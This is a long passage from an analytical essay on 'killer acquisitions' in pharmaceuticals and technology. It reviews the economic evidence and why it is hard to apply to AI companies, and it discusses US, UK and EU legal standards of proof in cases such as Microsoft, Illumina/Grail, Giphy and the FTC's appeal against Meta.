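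Suppose that finishing the drug costs $20 million and has a 50% chance of success. The small company expects to make 0.5 × 60 − 20 = $10 million, so it continues. The incumbent would expect to lose $5 million (0.5 × 30 − 20 = −5) if it owned the drug, so it would stop. As in Gilbert and Melamed's example, the incumbent still gains by buying the company. It can pay the owners the $10 million they expect to make, close the project, and avoid an expected loss of $25 million from competition, which leaves it $15 million ahead. Patients lose a 50% chance of a second treatment and lower prices.

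An owner continues a project when *ρ*Δ − *k* ≥ *L*, where *ρ* is the chance of success, Δ is the extra profit from success, *k* is the cost of finishing and *L* is the project's scrap value. If *L* is zero, the small company in the example will spend up to $30 million to finish the drug and the incumbent up to $15 million. Killer acquisitions happen when the cost is between those two figures. Below $15 million the incumbent finishes the drug itself, although it will charge more than two rivals would, and above $30 million nobody finishes it. An incumbent may kill a drug even if it is the better developer. In the example, it would continue only if its chance of success were at least two in three, compared with the small company's one in two.

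The model also predicts that a buyer has less reason to kill a new drug when the buyer has many competitors or a patent that is about to expire. If ten companies already sell similar drugs, a new one takes most of its sales from the other nine, so the buyer loses little by launching it. And once the buyer's patent expires, cheap copies will take its profit anyway.

### What happened to 16,015 drugs

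The researchers used Pharmaprojects, a database that records the progress of each drug project regardless of who owns it. They followed 16,015 projects that 4,637 companies had started between 1989 and 2010. For 22 per cent of the projects, another company bought the developer, and in nearly a quarter of those cases the buyer had an overlapping drug. The researchers counted two drugs as overlapping only if both treated the same condition in the same way, so a calcium channel blocker for high blood pressure would overlap with another calcium channel blocker for that condition but not with an ACE inhibitor.

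For each project and year, the researchers checked whether the database recorded any development work, such as a new trial or a patent application. They then compared drugs of the same age and type before and after a purchase. A buyer without an overlapping drug has the ordinary reasons to drop a project but no product to protect, so any extra closures by buyers with an overlapping drug may come from the wish to protect it.

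After a purchase by a non-overlapping buyer, a drug project had a 17.5 per cent chance of showing some development in a given year. With an overlapping buyer the chance was 13.4 per cent, which is 23.4 per cent lower, although the two groups had looked alike before the purchases. Overlapping buyers were also 20.9 per cent more likely to do no further work on a drug. Among the drugs that did get further work, the researchers found no difference between the two kinds of buyer, so overlapping buyers were not merely slower.

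As the model predicted, the drop appeared in markets with few existing drugs, where overlapping buyers were 36.3 per cent less likely than other buyers to continue development. In more crowded markets there was no significant difference. The evidence on patents is consistent with this, but it comes from a small sample and changes with the statistical method.

The gap of 4.1 percentage points has a standard error of 1.9, so the usual 95 per cent range runs from about 0.4 to 7.8 points. The evidence that overlapping buyers closed more projects is firm, but how many more is much less certain.

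The researchers estimated the number of killer acquisitions from development rates rather than identifying them one by one. They assumed that a fraction *n* of overlapping purchases were killers, whose projects had no later development, and that the rest continued at the normal rate of 17.5 per cent. The observed rate for overlapping purchases was 13.4 per cent, so 13.4 = (1 − *n*) × 17.5, which gives *n* = 23.4 per cent. Since 22.7 per cent of all purchases overlapped, killers made up 5.3 per cent of the total, or about 46 a year. If the normal rate is instead the 19.9 per cent for projects that nobody bought, the estimate rises to 7.4 per cent, or 63 a year.

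The researchers call these estimates conservative, because some buyers who mean to end a project may do token work on it, and because buyers with related expertise should otherwise have done better than average. But the calculation also counts every unexplained closure as a killer acquisition. Using the 95 per cent confidence interval in the same calculation puts the share of acquisitions anywhere from 0.5 to 10 per cent. The researchers estimate that preventing the loss of development on overlapping projects would keep about 13 more projects going each year. That is far fewer than the 46 killer acquisitions a year, because most drug projects stall whoever owns them.

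### Deals just below the reporting line

American rules required companies to report every deal above $200 million, a threshold that rises each year with the economy. Deals between $50 million and $200 million had to be reported only if both companies passed a size test. Small drug developers usually failed it, so most of these purchases had to be reported only if they exceeded $200 million.

Cunningham and colleagues looked at purchases priced within 5 per cent of the threshold for reporting a merger to the US antitrust authorities. Purchases of drugs that overlapped with the buyer's own bunched just below the threshold, and other purchases did not. Of the drugs bought just below it, 1.8 per cent eventually reached the market, against 9.1 per cent of those bought just above. Because cheaper drugs might be worse drugs, the researchers repeated the comparison around an arbitrary value of $150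 million and found no significant difference.

This is suggestive evidence that some buyers priced their deals to avoid review. But it may rest on very few drugs, since one launch among 56 projects and six among 66 would produce the same percentages. The bunching is harder to explain innocently, because a buyer with nothing to hide has little reason, apart from the cost of filing, to care whether its deal falls above or below the threshold. The bunching also means that an authority studying only the deals it reviewed could miss the worst ones.

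### Innocent reasons for closing a project

The effect was larger when the target had only a single drug, which suggests that it did not come from buyers purchasing a company for one good drug and closing the others. Buyers also do not seem to have been after the underlying technology, since their later drugs were no closer in chemical structure to the ones they had bought, and they did not cite the targets' patents more often.

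The closures do not appear to be a side effect of buying companies for their staff. Cunningham and colleagues traced the targets' inventors through patent records and found that only 22 per cent went to work for the buyer. Those inventors averaged 4.57 patents in the five years before the deal and 3.16 in the five years after, a surprising drop if the buyer wanted their talent. The average for inventors who went elsewhere fell only from 4.36 to 4.09. The researchers could not link inventors to particular unfinished drugs, so some buyers may still have kept the few people they wanted.

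The evidence counts against a fourth possibility, that buyers were getting failing projects cheaply. The projects had not slowed before the sale, and overlapping buyers paid about as much as others.

Economists Incorporated's *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry* raises the best remaining objection, which is that a company with a similar drug may see sooner that a project won't work. This would explain the early closures without any bad motive. It doesn't easily explain why the closures occur in markets with few drugs, since a knowledgeable buyer should spot a bad drug in a crowded market too. The consultancy calls the study strong suggestive evidence, though not definitive, and that seems about right.

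Later work on drugs qualifies these findings. Malek, Seldeslachts and Veugelers (2025), in *Are M&As Spurring or Stifling Innovation?*, tracked diabetes drugs in development between 1997 and 2017. Most of the project closures they found came long before the drug was near the market. But when the buyer's and target's drugs used similar technology and would serve similar markets, some early acquisitions led to more patenting. Overlap alone is therefore a poor guide to which purchases are killer acquisitions, because it can bring useful shared knowledge as well as a reason to close the target's project.

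Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues (2025), who work for Cornerstone Research, report in *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions* that small firms' drugs were more likely to reach the market when a large company bought them than when another small firm did. This is plausible, since large companies have money and experience with trials. But it doesn't contradict the original finding on killer acquisitions, because large companies could be better at launching drugs in general and still close the few that threaten their own.

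A study for the European Commission by the consultancy Lear found that 37 per cent of drug deals could involve killer acquisitions and so warrant a detailed look, according to Paul Weiss' *Overview of the Lear Report and the DG-Comp Workshop* (2025). Because that figure covers possible killer acquisitions, it is not comparable with the estimate of 5.3 to 7.4 per cent.

### Technology companies

Florian Ederer, who co-wrote the drug study, later looked for killer acquisitions among technology companies. In *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions*, Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe (2025) compiled 1,190 purchases of start-ups by Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Facebook, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Qualcomm. No database tracks unfinished software, so they counted patents in each start-up's field. Patenting was usually rising before a purchase. It kept rising in fields where more purchases followed, and showed no significant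 change in fields with only one. Other inventors also cited a bought start-up's patents more often, by about 1.1 extra citations a year, while the average patent gets 0.8.

They conclude that these companies mostly buy to add to what they have, though they don't rule out individual killer acquisitions. The evidence counts against the idea that big technology companies routinely bury inventions, but it is much weaker on whether they remove competitors. Only 17 per cent of Facebook's targets and 24 per cent of Google's held any patents, so a method based on patents misses most of the deals that worry regulators. A start-up's ideas can also spread while its product disappears. More than half of the targets' employees had left the buyer within three years, and citations rose most where the buyer kept the fewest employees, perhaps because those who left took their knowledge with them.

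Berger, Calligaris and colleagues (2025), in *Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation*, a study of 60 countries for the OECD, followed companies instead of fields and got a more negative result. Start-ups patented less after a sale, and their buyers did not patent more to make up for it. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ederer and colleagues, since a field can flourish even after one of its start-ups slows down. It also doesn't prove that buyers killed the start-ups' projects, because companies tend to sell when they have just produced something good, and a slower period might have followed anyway.

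Researchers who look at products have trouble deciding what counts as a killer acquisition. *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025) notes that some people use the term for buying a company to close its product, and others for buying a competitor to remove the pressure it exerts. Its example is Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker company Fitbit, whose dashboard Google discontinued in July 2024. Closing one service some years later doesn't show that Google bought the company to shut it down. Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025), in *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*, cite a survey of 175 purchases from 2015 to 2017, which found that the five largest technology companies stopped supplying or updating a substantial portion of the products under their old names. This doesn't show that the products were shut down, because a product can lose its name and survive as a feature of something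 else.

One direct test found no evidence of killer acquisitions. *Killer Acquisitions: Evidence from EC Merger Cases in Digital Industries* used competitors' financial disclosures to examine what happened after mergers that the European Commission had reviewed. The targets' products did not disappear, and neither entry nor innovation fell. However, the sample is small and includes only reviewed deals. Evidence from American drug companies suggests that buyers making killer acquisitions prefer deals that escape review, so the sample may miss them.

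### The kill zone

A purchase can also affect start-ups that nobody buys. Venture capitalists talk of a "kill zone" around the largest platforms, where new companies are not worth funding. Lexxion's *Venture capital and antitrust* quotes an investor at New Enterprise Associates as saying, "We don't touch anything that comes too close to Facebook, Google or Amazon". It also quotes a managing director at Menlo Ventures who thinks investors don't worry much about the platforms.

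*Kill Zone*, by Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales of the University of Chicago, proposes a mechanism for the idea. The effort of switching and the old app's network effects both discourage customers from moving to a new app. If early users also expect the platform to buy the new app and build in its best features, they may as well wait. The app then attracts fewer users and is worth less, so investors put less money into the next one.

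They tested this on nine apps that Google or Facebook had bought. Chicago Booth reports that venture investment in the same space fell by more than 40 per cent over the following three years, whereas it grew by more than 40 per cent after other companies made similar purchases. But nine apps is a very small sample, and investment in start-ups varies a lot from year to year.

Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, in *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, used a far larger sample. They divided start-ups into 742 product markets and compared those where Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook or IBM had made a first purchase with similar markets where none of them had. Over five years, the rate at which new companies entered the markets with a purchase fell by more than 20 per cent relative to the comparison markets, in both the United States and the European Union. Venture funding fell by 56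 per cent in the EU and by more in the United States.

Part of this decline may be a return to normal, since buyers tend to choose markets while they are popular. At first, the American markets that the giants bought into had more start-ups forming and much more investment than the comparison markets, and by the fourth year entry had only fallen to about the same level. A return to normal doesn't explain the drop in investment as easily, because in one version of the test American investment fell significantly below that of the comparison markets from the fifth year on. Even so, Koski and colleagues accept that investors may have left because the best start-up had already been bought, not because they feared the buyer.

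Jin and colleagues found the opposite. They matched 2,023 American start-ups that other companies bought between 2014 and 2016 with start-ups that stayed independent, and used the wording of company descriptions to find others in the same line of business. Venture investment in the bought companies' lines of business tripled. Investors apparently took a successful sale as a sign that the area was promising. Purchases by the five biggest technology companies did not have a significantly different effect from other purchases.

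That last result is weaker than it sounds. Jin and colleagues say elsewhere in the article that the five made only 1.42 per cent of technology acquisitions in the 2010s. At that rate they would account for about 29 of the 2,023, so few that a real difference could easily go unnoticed. Two of the authors disclose consulting for companies in the study, and one worked at Amazon, though both have also worked at the FTC.

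Timing may reconcile some of these findings. Koski and colleagues cite earlier work in which venture funding rose after a big technology company's purchase but fell back within a few quarters, while the declines they found themselves took years to appear. Investors may rush in after a large sale and then lose interest. If so, banning such sales could also do harm. Jin and colleagues mention a model of the business software market in which banning start-up purchases would cut entry by 8 to 20 per cent.

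CCIA (2026), a report from a lobby group for technology companies, finds no evidence of a European kill zone up to 2021, on the grounds that venture capital in Europe was generally growing. This settles little, because total investment can grow while money moves away from markets close to the platforms' own, and kill-zone researchers try to measure that movement.

### How many flagged deals would be killers

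Suppose that 6 per cent of 1,000 deals are killer acquisitions, close to the drug estimate, and that officials have a screen that catches 80 per cent of killers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other deals. The screen catches 48 of the 60 killers and also flags 94 of the 940 harmless deals. It classifies about 89 per cent of all deals correctly, but about two in three of the 142 deals it flags are harmless, because harmless deals far outnumber killers.

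The answer changes a great deal across the range that the drug data allow.

| Share of deals that are killers | Killers caught | Harmless deals flagged | Killers as a share of flagged deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 of 5 | about 100 | 4% |
| 6% | 48 of 60 | 94 | 34% |
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 90 | 47% |

If 6 per cent of deals are killer acquisitions, the screen works very well for deciding which deals to investigate, because officials read 142 files instead of 1,000 and miss only 12 killers. It is much more doubtful as a rule for blocking deals. It would stop about two harmless deals for each killer, so by the expected-harm reasoning it is justified only if a killer does at least twice as much damage as a mistaken block.

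Going by the drug study, if officials flagged every overlapping purchase, they would flag 227 deals in 1,000, and 53 of those, fewer than one in four, would be killers on the researchers' lower estimate. If they flagged only overlapping purchases in markets with few existing drugs, a little over one in three would be killers, judging by the 36.3 per cent drop in development there. The invented screen is therefore about as accurate as the best simple rule from the drug data, and in other industries officials don't have the data to build one.

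### Why nobody can repeat the test on AI

The drug researchers could follow a project from one owner to the next because drug development leaves a public trail of patents, trials and regulators' reports. But companies formally reported the end of only 14 per cent of the projects, and the researchers had to infer the other closures from a lack of new events, which an active drug project keeps producing. An AI company may say nothing about a model until it releases it, so a lack of news could mean that it has abandoned the work or that the work is going well.

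A drug must also pass through three recognised phases of human trials. Each is expensive, so paying for the next one shows that a company is serious about the drug. Training a frontier model is expensive too, but its stages are private and differ between companies. Compute thresholds, the amounts of training computation above which developers take on legal duties, might bring some large projects to regulators' notice, but they would not provide a record of what became of each.

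Overlap would be even harder to measure for AI models. Pharmaprojects sorts drugs into 230 classes by condition, and then by how each drug works, before anyone knows whether a drug will sell. A general-purpose AI model can write software, answer medical questions and search the web, so it overlaps a little with nearly everything a large technology company offers. The categories that Koski and colleagues used, and the company descriptions that Jin and colleagues compared, classify whole companies and give little information about a particular unfinished model.

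Staff movements are also harder to interpret in AI than in pharmaceuticals. A drug's value lies mostly in a patented molecule, so if the buyer leaves the molecule unused and the inventors leave, it has gained little except the removal of a competitor. An AI start-up's value lies largely in its people, so if its project stops and its researchers join the buyer's next one, the buyer may have eliminated a competitor, hired a good team or both. This is one reason licence-and-hire deals are hard to judge.

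There are also too few cases in AI for a similar study. Cunningham and colleagues needed 16,015 drug projects to detect a gap of about four percentage points, and even then they could not measure it precisely. Barnett's survey of August 2025 listed fourteen developers of general-purpose models. Cunningham and colleagues also waited at least five years to see what became of each drug, and in that time an AI company would have replaced its models repeatedly for ordinary reasons.

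The model of the buyer's incentives still applies to AI, because it requires only an overlapping product, costly further development and weak existing competition. It suggests that officials should worry more about a company with a near-monopoly in an older product buying an AI start-up whose product could replace it than about one chatbot company buying another while several others remain.

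## What courts have required as proof

An official who suspects a dominant company is buying a future rival has to persuade a court. American courts have required the least proof in a case about a web browser, where the monopolist attacked its rival instead of buying it.

### Netscape's unproven threat

In the mid-1990s Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 95 per cent of personal computers with Intel-compatible chips. Most programs existed only for Windows, so few customers wanted another operating system and few developers wrote for one. Netscape's browser and the Java language might have changed this, because developers could build on them instead of Windows, and the resulting programs could in principle run on any computer.

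Microsoft acted early against Netscape's browser and Sun's Java. It stopped computer makers from removing its own browser, signed restrictive deals with 14 of the 15 largest internet access providers in North America, and misled Java developers into writing programs that worked only on Windows. The Department of Justice and a group of states sued in 1998.

In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, did not require proof that Netscape and Java would have brought real competition to operating systems if Microsoft had left them alone. The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, had ruled against Microsoft on most points but found too little evidence that they would have done so by then. Microsoft argued on appeal that without such evidence the government had no case. The appeals court reasoned that nobody can confidently reconstruct how a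 product would have developed without the conduct that stunted it, so the company responsible should bear the uncertainty. It asked whether excluding young rivals was the kind of conduct reasonably capable of contributing significantly to a lasting monopoly, and whether Netscape and Java were reasonably seen as threats when Microsoft acted, and answered yes to both. Hemphill and Wu's proposed rule for purchases borrows this wording.

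The judges called the test "rather edentulous", meaning toothless, and used it only to decide whether Microsoft had broken the law. The appeals court threw out Jackson's order to split Microsoft in two, partly because he had not held a hearing on remedies, and said a break-up would need clearer evidence that Microsoft's conduct had actually preserved its monopoly. The government soon stopped asking for a break-up and settled for limits on Microsoft's behaviour.

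### Would the outsider have entered?

The government has done worse in merger cases under section 7 of the Clayton Act when its case depended on a rival that had not yet entered the market. In 2014 Steris, an American company that sterilises medical devices for their manufacturers, agreed to buy Britain's Synergy Health for $1.9 billion. Steris and one competitor, Sterigenics, did most of this work in the United States. Synergy sterilised with X-rays at a plant in Switzerland and had been planning to bring the method to the United States. The FTC sued in 2015 to stop the merger, arguing that it would end that plan.

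Judge Dan Polster asked whether Synergy would probably have entered the American market by building at least one X-ray plant there within a reasonable time. Synergy had dropped the project a few months after agreeing to the merger, and the FTC suspected the merger was the reason. Synergy's executives testified that no customer had committed to the service and that the machines cost too much. Polster believed them and refused to block the deal, and the FTC gave up the case.

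A company's managers know best what it would have done alone, but by the time of a hearing they usually want the merger. Polster could at least check their account against records of talks with customers and suppliers. A company with a younger product may have no such records.

In *FTC v. Meta Platforms* (2023), the possible new competitor was the buyer. Meta had agreed in 2021 to buy Within, which made Supernatural, a workout app for virtual-reality headsets. The FTC argued that Meta would otherwise have built its own fitness app, perhaps by adapting its rhythm game Beat Saber. Judge Edward Davila accepted much of the agency's case, including that virtual-reality fitness apps were a very young but highly concentrated market, and that the loss of a potential competitor could make a merger illegal.

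The FTC lost because it did not prove a "reasonable probability" that Meta would have entered the market. Davila took that phrase to mean a likelihood noticeably greater than 50 per cent. Meta had the money and the engineers, but it had no studio for producing workouts and little experience with fitness, and he saw little evidence that the Beat Saber idea had been a serious plan. Meta's enthusiasm for fitness did not show that it would have built an app if it could not buy one. He refused the injunction in January 2023, and the deal closed soon afterwards.

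In both cases the FTC asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that pauses a deal while the agency's own slower proceedings continue. In theory it had only to show that it was likely to succeed in those proceedings, but each deal went ahead once the judge refused the injunction.

### A market still in the laboratory

The FTC did better in challenging Illumina's purchase of Grail, even though hardly any products existed. Illumina, the dominant maker of DNA-sequencing machines, had founded Grail and spun it off, and in 2020 it agreed to buy the company for about $8 billion. Grail was developing a blood test to detect many kinds of cancer early. Several other companies were working on similar tests and needed Illumina's machines. The FTC feared that Illumina would favour Grail by charging those companies more, or by serving them late or badly.

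Grail began selling its test in 2021, while its competitors were still running trials. An administrative judge at the FTC ruled for Illumina in 2022, largely because he thought harm to products so far from sale was too speculative. The FTC's commissioners overruled him in 2023 and ordered Illumina to sell Grail. They defined the market as the research, development and commercialisation of these tests, which meant that companies could compete in it before they had anything to sell.

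In December 2023 the federal appeals court in New Orleans, the Fifth Circuit, accepted the Federal Trade Commission's market definition and its finding that Illumina had both the means and the motive to hold back Grail's competitors, but sent the case back. Illumina had offered every customer a twelve-year supply contract on equal terms, and the commissioners had in effect asked whether the offer would remove the harm entirely. The court said the offer only had to reduce the harm enough that the merger was no longer likely to lessen competition substantially. Illumina announced within days that it would give up Grail, which became independent again in 2024, after a separate dispute over whether the European Commission could review the deal.

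The FTC did better against Illumina than in Steris or Within because it didn't have to predict whether any particular company would succeed. Illumina already controlled a machine that all the companies needed, and the research it could disrupt was already under way. Officials can often prove such facts in a new industry. An AI company that buys a supplier of something its rivals need would raise a similar question, whereas the purchase of a small model developer would look more like Steris.

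### The same percentage, applied to different questions

Britain's merger authority, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), needs a realistic prospect of harm to open an in-depth investigation. To block the deal after that investigation, it must find that harm is more likely than not, a standard British lawyers call the balance of probabilities.

The European Union uses the same threshold. In 2016 the European Commission blocked a merger between O2 and Three, two British mobile networks. A lower EU court annulled the decision in 2020 because it thought the Commission had to show a strong probability of harm. The Court of Justice reversed that ruling in July 2023, in *Commission v CK Telecoms*, and held that the Commission has to show only that harm is more likely than not. The same standard applies when the Commission clears a merger, so the law has no presumption for or against mergers.

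These standards are formally close to the one Davila used, but the results can differ depending on what has to be more likely than not. American courts check each element of a potential competition claim separately, whereas British law applies the balance of probabilities to the overall conclusion. Suppose officials are 70 per cent sure that a start-up would have entered and 70 per cent sure that its entry would have made a noticeable difference. Each element passes on its own, but if the two estimates are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. An official who applies the test only to the overall conclusion should therefore allow the deal.

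Asking the overall question can also help an authority. If a purchase could harm competition in three independent ways, each with a 25 per cent chance, none would meet the standard of proof alone, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 per cent.

An authority can also change what it is predicting. Meta bought Giphy, a library of short looping images, in 2020. Giphy had only started to sell advertising, and only in the United States, so few people would have expected it to become a serious rival to Meta. In 2021 the CMA ordered Meta to sell Giphy because it found that Giphy's effort to build an advertising business was valuable competition and would have pushed others to innovate. The Competition Appeal Tribunal accepted this reasoning in 2022. The CMA could be more than 50 per cent sure that the effort mattered without being that sure it would succeed. The formal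 standard was no lower than in the Within case, decided a few months later, but it was much easier to meet. The newer European guidelines on innovation develop this focus on the effort to compete further.

All these standards have the weakness that Hemphill's expected-harm argument identifies. A 20 per cent chance of an enormous loss would not meet any of them unless an authority redescribed the loss in the way the CMA did.

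### One purchase, two American tests

If Microsoft had bought Netscape in 1995 instead of fighting it, computer users would have lost a possible competitor to Windows, whichever legal test a court applied. Under section 7, the government would have had to show that Netscape would probably have become a rival to Windows in the near future. It would almost certainly have lost. Even after a long trial, with far more evidence than a merger reviewer would have had in 1995, Judge Jackson could not find that Netscape would have become one by the time he ruled. Under the test from *United States v. Microsoft*, the government could have won by showing that Netscape was a reasonable threat, provided the court treated the purchase as an act of exclusion.

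Here is how the tests treat four invented purchases, assuming that the government can prove everything else it needs.

| Buyer's market share | Chance that the target becomes a rival soon | Actual potential competition, section 7 | *Microsoft* test, section 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | Lawful | Unlawful if buying counts as exclusion |
| 95% | 70% | Unlawful | Unlawful if buying counts as exclusion |
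| 45% | 70% | Unlawful | No claim, because the buyer has no monopoly |
| 45% | 20% | Lawful | No claim, because the buyer has no monopoly |

The *Microsoft* test is easier in one respect, because the government need not prove that the rival would have succeeded, but the government must first prove a monopoly. Steris shared its market with another large firm, so section 2 would probably have been useless against it, however likely Synergy was to enter.

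Courts explain the difference partly by the scope of the statutes. Section 7 covers every purchase by every company, and most companies have no power over any market, so if a small chance of lost competition were enough, the government could block many harmless deals. Section 2 applies only to monopolists that have done something wrong. That fault is also a reason for the difference, because a monopolist that cripples a young rival destroys the evidence of what the rival would have become, and judges see no reason to let it benefit from the missing evidence. Companies buy each other for ordinary reasons all the time, so a judge reviewing a purchase has not yet found that the buyer did anything wrong.

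This second reason is weaker when a monopolist buys a company that threatens it. After the purchase, nobody can observe how the target would have fared alone, just as nobody could observe how Netscape would have fared without Microsoft's campaign against it. A purchase may also improve the product, which an attack on a rival rarely does, so judges have some reason to require more proof than they did against Microsoft in 2001, though they don't have to require a probability above one half.

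The case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp could have settled whether buying a rival can count as exclusion. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recalls his 2022 holding that the FTC had plausibly alleged that the purchases were acts of monopolisation. His final ruling depended on whether Meta had a monopoly at all, so he never decided whether the purchases were illegal.

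### A monopoly in 2025

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020. After a trial of more than six weeks, Judge Boasberg ruled on 18 November 2025 that the agency had to prove that Meta had a monopoly in 2025. He based this requirement on section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the FTC seek injunctions in federal court when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The FTC had argued that it could also seek a remedy for an old violation that was still doing damage. Boasberg thought this might be a sensible rule, but not the one Congress had enacted.

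The choice of date mattered because the apps had changed. By January 2025, posts from friends took up only 17 per cent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 per cent of the time they spent on Instagram. They spent most of the rest watching videos from strangers, chosen by an algorithm, much as on TikTok. Boasberg wrote that the market the FTC had defined, apps for keeping up with friends and family, may have existed when the agency sued, or when it approved the purchases in 2012 and 2014, but no longer did.

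Most of the trial evidence on TikTok and YouTube concerned where people go when they leave Meta's apps. Boasberg most favoured an experiment by John List, an economist whom Meta hired. List tracked the phones of 6,000 people and then paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those he paid cut their use by about two-thirds. List compared each app's share of the freed time with its share of the person's time before the payments. If someone had spent 10 per cent of their time on an app and then gave it 27 per cent of the freed hours, the ratio was 2.7, which suggests that the app was a substitute and not just a popular way to pass the time.

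| App that gained time | Ratio among people paid to use Facebook less | Ratio among people paid to use Instagram less |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Snapchat ranked below both of the apps that the FTC had left out of its market, although the FTC considered it Meta's main remaining competitor there. When Meta's apps went down for several hours in October 2021, TikTok also gained the most use, followed by YouTube. After India banned TikTok in 2020, List compared the country with a weighted average of others that had shown similar patterns before the ban. Nine months after the ban, Indians were spending over 60 per cent more time on Facebook, with no change in the comparison group. Their time on Instagram had risen by 150 per cent, against about 25 per cent in the other countries.

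This evidence is good, but it does not directly answer the legal question, which was whether Meta could profitably make its apps about 5 per cent worse than they would be under competition. Boasberg acknowledged that nothing in the record measured that. The FTC also raised the *Cellophane* fallacy, named after a 1956 Supreme Court case about packaging. A monopolist raises its price until customers start to leave, so at that price even poor substitutes look like competitors. Boasberg was not persuaded, although he reasoned elsewhere in the ruling that Meta was probably already showing users as many advertisements as they would tolerate. Any profit-maximising company does that, including a monopolist, so List's volunteers might have behaved in much the same way if the FTC had been right. The Indian figures are harder to explain this way, because they show how much time TikTok had been taking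 from Meta.

With TikTok and YouTube in the market, Meta's share of the time people spent was about 30 per cent, too low for a monopoly in any American court. Boasberg called YouTube's inclusion more debatable and also considered the market without it. Hemphill, the FTC's expert, put Meta's share of time without YouTube at 54 per cent, down from an estimate of 58 per cent in 2022. Meta had around 60 per cent of users. Courts have usually wanted a share of 65 to 75 per cent or more, and Boasberg thought Meta's falling share made a monopoly even less likely.

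The judge left open the possibility that Meta's apps, though better than ten years ago, were worse than they would have been with more competition. He wrote that direct proof of this was "elusive", and he would consider it as a harm only if the FTC first proved a monopoly. The court therefore never reached the question the FTC most wanted answered, since the agency's original complaint was that Meta had bought the companies that might have supplied that competition.

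### The argument over the date

The FTC's main argument on appeal is that Judge Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). On this reading, "is violating" describes what the FTC must believe when it files the complaint, and a defendant does not escape liability if its market changes before the verdict.

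Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia support the agency in the Texas Office of the Attorney General's *Brief for Texas, Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado, the District of Columbia, Delaware, Florida* (2026). They want judges to decide first whether the company broke the law on the facts at the time of the complaint, then choose a remedy that suits current facts. States and private companies sue under a similarly worded law, and the brief lists decisions from six federal appeals courts that measured market power with figures from before or around the time of filing. In one 1998 case, the judges looked at evidence from 1995 to 1998. The states know of no appeals court that has cleared a company under that law by looking only at the facts on the date of the verdict.

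The states also point to *United States v. Microsoft*, in which the appeals court refused to judge monopoly power differently in fast-moving industries. It told judges to account for rapid change when designing the remedy, and said a finding of illegality is useful even if little can be done afterwards, because other companies learn what is forbidden. The states fear that Boasberg's rule rewards delay. A company whose share is falling will be more eager to give the court its latest figures than one whose share is rising.

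The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports Meta, notes in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the FTC needs only "reason to believe" in a violation to sue, but "proper proof" of one to win a permanent injunction. The Chamber reads both standards as applying to a present violation, with a heavier burden of proof for the injunction. The FTC asked Congress in 2021 to add the words "has violated" to the statute, and Congress did not. The Chamber also warns that no merger would ever be final if the FTC could undo one after a decade because of market conditions that no longer exist. Like the FTC, the Chamber relies partly on the absence of a case against its position, saying that no court in more than 50 years has recognised the power the FTC now claims.

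The Chamber's argument is stronger when it compares section 13(b) with the FTC's older procedure, in which the agency brings a case before its own administrative judges. That procedure covers any company that "has been or is using" unfair methods, so the FTC can pursue past conduct if it starts there. The Illumina case took that route and reached a federal appeals court decision in under three years, less time than Boasberg's court took to reach a verdict on Meta. An FTC loss on appeal would therefore still leave the agency a way to challenge old mergers. The worry about finality is also less serious if courts follow the states' two steps, because a judge could find that a purchase was illegal without breaking up the company. The FTC has been asking for more than that.

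Meta filed its answer in August 2026. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) quotes the company telling the court that friends' posts make up less than 15 per cent of Facebook's news feed and 5 per cent of Instagram's. Those figures are a strong defence if the judges look at the present, but would be irrelevant to a ruling based on 2012.

According to MLex's *American Antitrust Institute backs US FTC's case against Meta on appeal* (2026), the institute, which favours stronger enforcement, told the judges that a company without a monopoly would have no reason to spend billions on young rivals, since removing one or two of them would not protect it from its other competitors. This fits Gilbert and Melamed's algebra, in which the buyer gains by keeping a monopolist's profit. But the prices Facebook paid for Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 are at best evidence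 of what it thought of its position at the time.

Even if the FTC persuades the appeals court that December 2020 is the right date to examine, it may still lose the case. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, and Meta estimated that it caused almost a quarter of the time Instagram lost in 2019. In the first half of 2020 people used Meta's apps about 5 per cent less than the company had expected, partly because of TikTok. A judge looking at December 2020 would therefore see TikTok as a weaker rival than Boasberg did, but still a rival. The agency would then have to prove that the purchases were anticompetitive and persuade the court to undo them. It was still pressing the appeal in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026), and the appeals court had not ruled by then.

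### Google, and a market that formed during the trial

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in the Department of Justice's search case that Google had illegally protected its monopoly, mainly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default. Before he decided on a remedy, chatbots had started to answer questions that people used to type into Google. Mehta observed that no witness at the first trial, in 2023, had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines. But the first witness at the remedies hearing in 2025 put it at the centre of the case.

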